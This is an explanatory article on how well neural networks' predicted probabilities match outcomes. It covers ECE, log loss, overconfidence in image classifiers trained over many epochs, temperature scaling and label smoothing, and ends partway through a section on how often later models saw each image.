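# Single-pass training, repeated data and the calibration of neural networks

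## What are calibration, log loss and epochs?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated weather model gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of the days with that forecast. Calibration matters for neural networks because people increasingly act on the probabilities these networks give.

Neural networks have a mixed record on calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers of the time were overconfident, meaning that their average confidence was higher than their accuracy. Those classifiers had trained on the same images many times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that large language models, before any tuning to follow instructions, usually assign probabilities to the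 next piece of text that match the frequencies in real text. Language models see most of their training text about once. Perhaps a network's probabilities stay accurate while every training example is new and become less accurate once examples repeat. But image classifiers and language models differ in many other ways, and testing this idea requires exact definitions.

### Confidence, calibration and ECE

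A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "truck". The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

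Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits double, the top probability rises to 0.87 but the ranking stays the same, so a network can become much more confident without changing its answers.

Confidence is the probability a model gives to the answer it ranks first. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions with confidence *p* are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

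Researchers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, because no test set has enough predictions at an exact value like 0.8314. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. The points lie along the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

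Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and |B_m| the number of predictions in bin *m*. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the upper bin is 48/60 = 0.8, which is 0.1 below the confidence. Accuracy in the lower bin is 24/40 = 0.6, which equals the confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

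In this case the model is also overconfident by 0.06, since its average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.72. But the ECE can differ from this overall gap. If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.6 had been right, the lower bin would have been underconfident by 0.15 and the ECE would have doubled to 0.12, even though average confidence and accuracy would both have been 0.78. A high ECE shows that confidence and accuracy disagree, but only the sign of the gaps shows whether the model is overconfident.

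### How the bins affect the result

The altered example also shows a weakness of ECE. Ten equal bins keep the two groups of predictions apart, but with only two bins, both groups fall in the bin above 0.5. One group's overconfidence then cancels the other's underconfidence, and the ECE drops from 0.12 to zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that this kind of cancellation can make calibration appear to improve.

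Changing the number of bins can change the ECE drastically. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a case with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A model gives label 1 a probability slightly below one half for the first input and slightly above one half for the second. With an odd number of bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero. With an even number, a bin boundary at one half separates them and the ECE is nearly 0.5.

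Such a case is contrived, but the choice of bins matters for real models too. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, sampling noise aside, averaging within bins can hide calibration error but never add to it. They then used a standard method to correct the confidence of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. Their main measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, though they found the same pattern with ECE. Making the bins ever finer does not solve the problem, because each bin then holds few predictions and its accuracy becomes a noisy estimate.

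In *Beyond 0–100*, for example, Dai and Wang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and write down its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For the same answers, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins containing equal numbers of predictions. Written confidence clusters on a few round numbers such as 95, so its ECE is especially sensitive to where the bin boundaries fall. For any kind of confidence, though, it is safest to compare ECE figures only when the bins and the test data match, and to put little weight on differences of a percentage point or two between papers.

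### Log loss

Neural classifiers usually train on log loss rather than ECE. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, which is infinite if the model gave the correct answer a probability of zero.

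The expected log loss of a forecast is the uncertainty in the outcome, which no forecast can change, plus a penalty for the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. The penalty is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise, so forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. For an event that happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9.

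*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) further divides the penalty into calibration error and information about the outcome that was in the input but that the model didn't use. A calibrated model can still be a poor one because it can leave such information unused.

Suppose half the mornings in a town are cloudy and half are clear. Rain follows 70% of the cloudy mornings and 10% of the clear ones, so the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, is 40%. Of the town's three forecasters, one always states the base rate, one states the true probability for each kind of morning, and one states probabilities that are much too high on cloudy mornings and much too low on clear ones. Their long-run results are as follows.

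| Forecaster | Chance of rain stated (cloudy / clear) | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 / 0.40 | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| True probabilities | 0.70 / 0.10 | 80% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 / 0.01 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.70 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated because the forecast is always a 40% chance of rain, and it rains 40% of the time. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, uses the same kind of forecaster to separate calibration from accuracy. The overconfident forecaster is right as often as the one who knows the true probabilities, but has a worse log loss than the base-rate forecaster. Accuracy depends only on which answer is given the highest probability, while log loss also depends on the probabilities themselves.

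On a finite sample, an uninformed forecaster can even have a lower ECE than one who knows the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who states each true probability has an ECE of at least 1/3 if each distinct forecast forms its own group, because each group then contains a single event that either happened or did not. Coarser bins reduce this problem, but a low ECE on its own is weak evidence of a good model, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy or log loss.

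### Epochs, fresh data and overfitting

Predicting the true probabilities minimizes the expected log loss, the average over all the cases the model could be given. Training can only lower the loss on the available examples. The training algorithm computes the log loss on a small batch of them, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch.

An epoch is one pass over the training data. In single-pass training, the network uses each example only once. Repeated data are examples that the network uses more than once, either because training lasts several epochs or because the data contain duplicates. If a news story appears on fifty websites in a collection of web text, the network trains on it fifty times in a single epoch. One epoch over a large corpus is therefore only roughly a single pass.

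*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained for 100 epochs on a fixed set of 10,000 images with networks trained on 10,000 new images in each of 100 rounds. Every network processed a million images in total, but only in the second group were they all different.

A network overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not apply to new ones. Researchers detect this by testing the network on data held out of training. The generalization gap is the difference between the network's error on held-out data and its error on the training data. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 8% of the held-out ones has a gap of seven percentage points.

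Overfitting can also show up in a model's predicted probabilities. In log-loss overfitting, the held-out log loss rises while the training log loss is still falling. This may not show up in accuracy, just as the overconfident weather forecaster was right as often as the well-informed one.

Carrell and colleagues define a matching quantity for calibration. Their calibration generalization gap is the difference between the ECE on held-out data and the ECE on training data, and it gives a simple bound:

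$$\text{held-out ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{held-out ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

The inequality follows from arithmetic alone, and it is useful because it separates two ways a network can be miscalibrated. The network may fail to match the frequencies even in its training data, or it may match them there but not in new data. If repetition does harm calibration, we would expect the harm to appear mainly in the second term.

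### Language models as classifiers

These definitions all apply to language models too. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The correct label is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

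Next-token calibration means that a model's probabilities for the next token match the observed frequencies. Across all the places where it gives some token a 70% probability, that token comes next 70% of the time. Like a base-rate forecaster, a model could ignore the preceding text and always give each token its overall frequency in the language. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this model would be fully calibrated, although it would be useless for writing a sentence.

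Next-token calibration is also not enough to determine how far to trust a whole answer. When a multiple-choice question calls for a single letter, the next-token probabilities are the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence is harder to measure for an open question because, as Nakkiran and colleagues note, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens.

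Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text by lowering its log loss. The result is called a base model. Developers usually then tune it with example instructions or with human preferences between answers. This tuning has other goals and can change the model's probabilities, so the comparison with image classifiers uses base models, which, like the classifiers, are trained only to lower log loss.

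ECE also usually tests only the probability of the top answer, a limitation that matters more with a long list of classes. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.4, standard ECE checks that 0.4 and ignores how the remaining 0.6 is spread over the other tokens. This matters little for a classifier that is nearly sure of most images, but language models often generate text by sampling from the whole distribution, so the lower-ranked probabilities affect what they write.

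Most tokens are too rare for the obvious remedy, which is to compute a separate ECE for each one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-ECE* that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences, and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer. They instead pool the probabilities of all tokens into one set of bins and compare each bin's average probability with how often those tokens came next. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 for a model with two billion parameters, the pooled measure varied by about 8% relative to its mean, compared with 41% for the token-by-token version. However, nearly all the pooled probabilities are close to zero, and there are so many of them that they can outweigh the few large ones, a problem Nixon and colleagues had already described for classifiers with many classes.

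## Why did image classifiers trained for many epochs become overconfident?

Neural networks were once among the best-calibrated methods in machine learning. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities without correction, unlike methods such as naive Bayes, which pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. In a talk with the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) described testing 2,000 models on each of seven problems. Neural networks and bagged decision trees, which average the predictions of many trees, did best of the seven kinds of model.

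Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks had lost this property. The earlier problems had only two classes, so the two results are not directly comparable, but Guo and colleagues also trained an old design and a new one on the same images. The old design was LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, and the new one was a 110-layer ResNet, which has shortcut connections that make such a deep network trainable. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each collection has 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

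| Data | Network | Test error | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's ECE was more than three times LeNet's, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The difference between the two networks was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The ResNet still had lower log loss on both datasets, because it was much better at telling the classes apart, which more than made up for its probabilities being too extreme.

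### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied four features of modern networks, mostly on CIFAR-100, to see which went with poor calibration. They made ResNets deeper with 64 filters per layer (a filter detects one small pattern across the image), and made 14-layer ResNets wider by adding filters. ECE rose substantially in both cases, though even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

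Batch normalization, which makes deep networks easier to train by keeping the values inside them in a steady range, had a similar effect. It slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration at both low and high learning rates.

Weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, reduced overconfidence, but by 2015 the best ImageNet models used about a tenth as much of it as earlier ones. In a 110-layer ResNet, ECE fell as weight decay increased, and it kept falling well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore choose too little for good calibration.

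Guo and colleagues say that they cannot claim causality. Their experiments are reasonable evidence that each feature affects ECE in the networks they tried, but they don't show how. One possibility is that greater depth, greater width, batch normalization and weaker weight decay all make it easier for a network to fit its training images almost perfectly.

### Log loss rises while accuracy improves

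The best clue to the cause is a record of one network during training. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, by ten at epochs 250 and 375.

Test error and test log loss both dropped sharply at epoch 250. Log loss then began to rise, and the network overfitted to it for the rest of training. Over the same period, test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network classified about 200 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network was learning to classify more accurately in a way that made its probabilities less reliable.

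In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the loss separately for the test images it classified correctly and incorrectly. After the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150, the average loss on the correctly classified images kept falling, but the average loss on the misclassified images rose as the network became more confident in its wrong answers.

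Part of that rise could be a selection effect. The network learned to classify some of the easier mistakes correctly, which left the harder ones in the misclassified group. But selection cannot explain the whole rise, because the average over all the test images rose too. That average would have fallen if the only change had been that the network corrected some of its mistakes.

Of the stopping points that Mukhoti and colleagues compared, epoch 151 had the lowest validation ECE, with a test ECE of 1.7% and a test error of 7.3%. By epoch 350, the ECE had risen to 4.4% and the error had fallen to 5.0%. Stopping at epoch 151 would have given much better calibration but nearly 50% more mistakes.

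Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found this pattern in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Calibration first improved with more passes over the data and then got worse. ECE was lowest at epoch 60, and it was higher at epoch 40 than at epoch 200. Images on which the network was still unsure at epoch 60 later reached almost the same confidence as the easy ones.

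### Why the logits keep growing

The form of the log loss explains why training does not stop once the answers are right. Suppose there are two classes, and let the margin *m* be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The network is right when *m* is positive, and its loss on the example is

$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.002 at a margin of 6.

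Early in training, the network gets many training images wrong, so their margins are negative. Multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 would increase the loss on those images, which limits how large the logits become. This limit disappears once every training margin is positive, because larger logits then reduce the loss on every training image. Training therefore continues to enlarge the logits even though the network already classifies every training image correctly.

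The network still misclassifies some held-out images, and their margins are negative. As the logits grow, these margins become more negative, and the loss on these images rises almost in proportion. The loss on the correctly classified held-out images is already close to zero, so it can fall only a little further. Eventually the total rise in loss exceeds the total fall, and the average held-out loss increases.

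Suppose a network has margins of +2, +2 and +1 on three training examples, and +2, +2 and −1 on three held-out examples. Suppose also that further training only multiplies every logit by 3.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training log loss | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Held-out log loss | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Held-out accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Held-out average confidence | 83% | 98% |

The training loss falls by about 90% while the held-out loss nearly doubles. At scale 3, the one held-out mistake has a loss of 3.05, and the two correct answers have a loss of 0.002 each.

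Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this growth has no end in a simpler setting. They studied linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs, on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier can sort without a mistake. After *t* steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, the weights are approximately

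$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

where ŵ is the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. The training loss falls roughly as 1/*t*. If ŵ misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log *t*. Meanwhile the direction of the weights slowly approaches that of ŵ, so held-out accuracy can keep improving. This would account for the way log loss and error moved apart in Guo and colleagues' network.

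The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is being trained and the rest of the network has settled. But Soudry and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an ordinary image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay.

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Training log loss | Held-out log loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
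| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the held-out log loss rose by 50% while the error barely changed. Soudry and colleagues argue that the model was not getting worse, since only its weights were growing, and they recommend using held-out error to decide when to stop. This is good advice for someone who needs only the label, but anyone who relies on the probabilities would be worse off at epoch 4,000 unless they corrected the scale afterwards.

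The mechanism also fits the effect of weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the logits eventually stop growing, even if the network makes no training mistakes, because further growth would add more to the penalty than it would take off the training loss. The choice of training algorithm may also matter. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that Muon, a recent alternative to standard gradient descent, produced unusually large margins on the training data. The networks' ECE was close to zero on those data, but they were severely overconfident on test data.

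### Temperature scaling

If the logits are simply too large, dividing them all by the same number should fix much of the problem. This is temperature scaling:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The network's weights and answers stay the same, so its accuracy does too. Guo and colleagues chose the value of *T* that gave the lowest log loss on the validation images. They popularized the method for neural networks, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

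The best temperature for the three held-out examples above can be worked out exactly. If *s* = 1/*T*, the average loss at scale 1 is

$$L(s) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\,2\log\left(1+e^{-2s}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{s}\right)\right]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives *e*³ˢ − 3*e*ˢ − 4 = 0, so *s* is about 0.79 and *T* about 1.3. This temperature lowers the loss slightly, from 0.522 to 0.513. At scale 3 the best temperature is three times as high, about 3.8, and the loss falls from 1.02 to the same 0.513. Temperature scaling undoes all the damage from the extra training because that training changed only the scale.

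The temperature that minimizes log loss does not necessarily make average confidence equal to accuracy. In the example, average confidence at that temperature is still 78%, compared with an accuracy of 67%, and making them equal would take a temperature of about 2.4. Reported temperatures therefore depend on the target used to choose them. Mukhoti and colleagues minimized validation ECE and found temperatures of 2.2 to 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100 for networks trained on log loss.

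Choosing the temperature requires held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best temperature as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the data used to choose it. If it makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which is equivalent to letting the logits grow without limit. If a network classifies all its training images correctly, tuning the temperature on those images would therefore make it more overconfident.

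Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, ECE fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own multiplier, but the multipliers came out nearly equal and the results were about the same, so most of the measured error came from the overall scale of the logits.

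The best temperature also rose throughout training on CIFAR-100, as it should if the logits were outgrowing the network's accuracy.

A more flexible correction replaced the single temperature with a full matrix of weights. For 100 classes, this meant fitting about 10,000 numbers on 5,000 validation images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5% and its test error from 27.8% to 38.8%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the small validation set.

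Temperature scaling can also show how much of a network's log loss comes from miscalibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, and estimates refinement error as the loss that remains after temperature scaling. During training, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs. Held-out log loss can therefore rise because calibration is getting worse, even while the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart.

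In Guo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, so about 30% of the loss came from wrongly scaled logits. LeNet's log loss fell by only 0.5%, from 1.664 to 1.656. Scaling therefore increased the ResNet's advantage over LeNet from about 0.16 to about 0.62.

But a single temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, a 110-layer ResNet classified 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It gave 97% of the images a confidence above 99% before temperature scaling, but only about 12% afterwards. Temperature scaling also doesn't explain how the logits became too large, because it would correct an error of scale equally well whether the cause was repeated data, the network's design or the training algorithm.

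### Did repetition cause the overconfidence?

Guo and colleagues trained all their networks on fixed sets of images and did not test training with new images in every epoch. Their study therefore cannot separate the effect of repeating images from the effect of training for longer.

In the training curves from both Guo and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues, log loss began to rise after a cut in the learning rate. Guo and colleagues' network had already made 250 passes over its images by then, and smaller steps may have allowed it to fit the last difficult ones. But overfitting can occur without a cut, since Soudry and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and their held-out loss still rose.

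Repetition alone is also not enough to produce severe overconfidence. LeNet trained on the same fixed set of images as the ResNet but had a much lower ECE, probably because it was too small to fit them all. If repeated data does harm calibration, the harm seems to depend on whether the network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly.

Guo and colleagues' results on larger datasets are weak evidence that training on more distinct images improves calibration. ImageNet has 1.3 million training images, about 29 times as many as CIFAR-100. The 152-layer ResNet had a test error of 22% on ImageNet, not far below the 28% of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, but its ECE was only a third as large. The evidence is weak because the two datasets also differ in their images and number of classes, and the networks had different training schedules.

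Researchers still disagree about how far overfitting explains overconfidence. *h-calibration* (2025) describes the link as partly hypothesis and partly observation, and cites many failed attempts to improve calibration by reducing overfitting. Mattei and Loureiro point to theoretical work on simple classifiers in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows relative to the amount of data. Some later, larger image models were also better calibrated than those of 2017.

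Carrell and colleagues' comparison of new and repeated images, five years after Guo and colleagues' study, tests the effect of repetition more directly.

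## Why were later and larger image models better calibrated?

By 2021, some image classifiers had hundreds of millions of parameters yet were better calibrated than those of 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Their main comparison covers seven families.

| Family | Design | Pretraining data |
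|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None |
| BiT | ResNets, some much wider than usual | Labelled images |
| ViT (vision transformer) | Transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches | Labelled images |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple fully connected layers that mix information across patches | Labelled images |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Variant of the ResNet | Social media images with hashtags |
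| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or vision transformer | Images with captions |

Every model family except CLIP trained on ImageNet, most of them in a shorter fine-tuning stage after pretraining. CLIP compares an image with the names of the ImageNet classes and picks the closest match. Minderer and colleagues tested the models on 40,000 ImageNet validation images and used another 10,000 to choose temperatures. They computed ECE with 100 bins, each holding the same number of predictions.

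BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ResNets of Guo and colleagues. Temperature scaling removed most of BiT's calibration advantage over the older ResNets. After scaling, a 50-layer BiT had an ECE of 1.85% and Guo and colleagues' 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 1.9%, though the two values were computed with different bins. ViT and MLP-Mixer were calibrated as well as the ResNets or better even after scaling, so a single temperature does not explain their good calibration.

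### Size, pretraining and architecture

Within most families, larger models made fewer mistakes but had slightly higher ECE. One vision transformer (ViT) misclassified 19.4% of the images and had an ECE of 1.0%, while a larger one misclassified 11.8% and had an ECE of 1.7%. Size does not explain the differences between families, because ViTs were better calibrated than BiTs at any accuracy, and changing a BiT's size did not make it match a ViT on both accuracy and calibration.

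Minderer and colleagues then compared BiT models pretrained on different datasets. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M is a private Google collection. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on ECE measured after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining data | Images | ECE, 50 layers | ECE, 101 layers and triple width |
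|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

Since neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences, Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture plays a major part. The two best-calibrated families don't use convolution, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern should be treated the same way anywhere in the image. They presented this as speculation and did not test the effect of architecture alone. The models also differed in how they were trained. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained the ResNets in *Big Transfer (BiT)* with stochastic gradient descent, while Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained the vision transformers in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* with Adam, which adapts the step size for each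 weight, and with a different weight decay. Training differences such as these could therefore also have affected calibration.

The differences in ECE are also small enough to depend on the choice of bins. Each bin held only 400 images, so noise would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero. Among the BiT models, the more accurate ones had higher ECE with some numbers of bins and lower ECE with others. The differences between families are more reliable, because log loss showed a similar pattern.

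Minderer and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift, on images that differ systematically from the training data. One test set adds blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five strengths. Error and ECE generally rose with corruption strength, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. In most families, the effect of size reversed on badly corrupted images, where larger models were better calibrated. The families also kept roughly the same order on natural shifts, such as drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes.

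### The training recipe matters too

A larger survey makes it harder to attribute better calibration to architecture alone. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from public collections. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or with the number of parameters. Within a family the correlation was often strong, but its direction differed between families. Calibration improved with size among XCiT models, which are transformers, and worsened with size among DLA models, which are convolutional.

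The best-calibrated model was a small vision transformer with an ECE of 0.5%. Other vision transformers did much worse because they were trained differently. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes, of which three gave excellent results. One of those three used no pretraining, while one of the other four included pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

Galil and colleagues could not explain the split. The only setting they still suspected was batch size, which was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others, but they doubted that this difference was enough. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, is another possible cause. According to their list of settings, all four weaker recipes used it and none of the successful ones did. Seven recipes are too few to show that CutMix was responsible. The successful recipes also still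 did better after temperature scaling, so CutMix could explain the split only if it affected more than the overall level of confidence.

Knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's probabilities, improved ECE more than any other training method in the survey. Pretraining on more data helped only slightly. Carrell and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that anything that narrows the gap between training and test error also improves calibration.

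### Why some newer models are underconfident

Some recent image models are underconfident rather than overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones and found that all three newer models were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the vision transformer's to 2.1%, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from the overall scale of its logits.

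One possible cause is label smoothing, which changes the targets in training. The usual target is a probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing takes a share ε of that probability and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes. The loss on a training image is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K}$$

Beyond this margin, larger logits increase the loss, so they don't grow indefinitely as they can under ordinary log loss. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the best margin is 9.1 and the confidence is 0.90. If a network gives that confidence to a group of new images and classifies 99% of them correctly, it is underconfident by nine percentage points.

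Minderer and colleagues trained a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Label smoothing mainly lowered confidence, which a temperature chosen on held-out data can do more precisely.

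Augmentation, which alters the training images at random, can also lower confidence. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A network trained mostly on such blends has few examples that warrant full confidence, but is tested on ordinary photographs. Distorting images or erasing parts of them may have a similar effect, because it makes the training images harder to classify than the test images. Confidence that matches accuracy during training may then be too low at test time.

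Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of augmentation, regularization, pretraining data and architecture, but they found that underconfidence can make a model look robust to distribution shift. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so an underconfident model becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Correcting a model's confidence on ordinary images can therefore worsen its calibration on shifted ones. For example, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted images.

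The results also changed with the task. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several of the models on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. Any advantage the transformers have on ImageNet therefore does not seem to come from their architecture alone.

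Models like CLIP can be underconfident for a simpler reason, the narrow range of their scores. CLIP measures how well an image matches each class name by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. If the softmax used these scores directly with 1,000 classes, the highest possible confidence would be about 0.7%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that raw similarities from CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, give nearly uniform probabilities, and it corrects them with a temperature. CLIP normally multiplies the similarities by a number learned in training. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, the best-calibrated version of CLIP, which had an extra layer trained for ImageNet, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the other models.

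### How many times did the models see each image?

Nearly all of the later, better-calibrated models were still trained on the same images many times, so larger datasets and less repetition may not explain their better calibration. The published schedules give the following numbers of passes in pretraining.

| Family | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| ViT | 300 | 30 or 90 | 7 or 14 |
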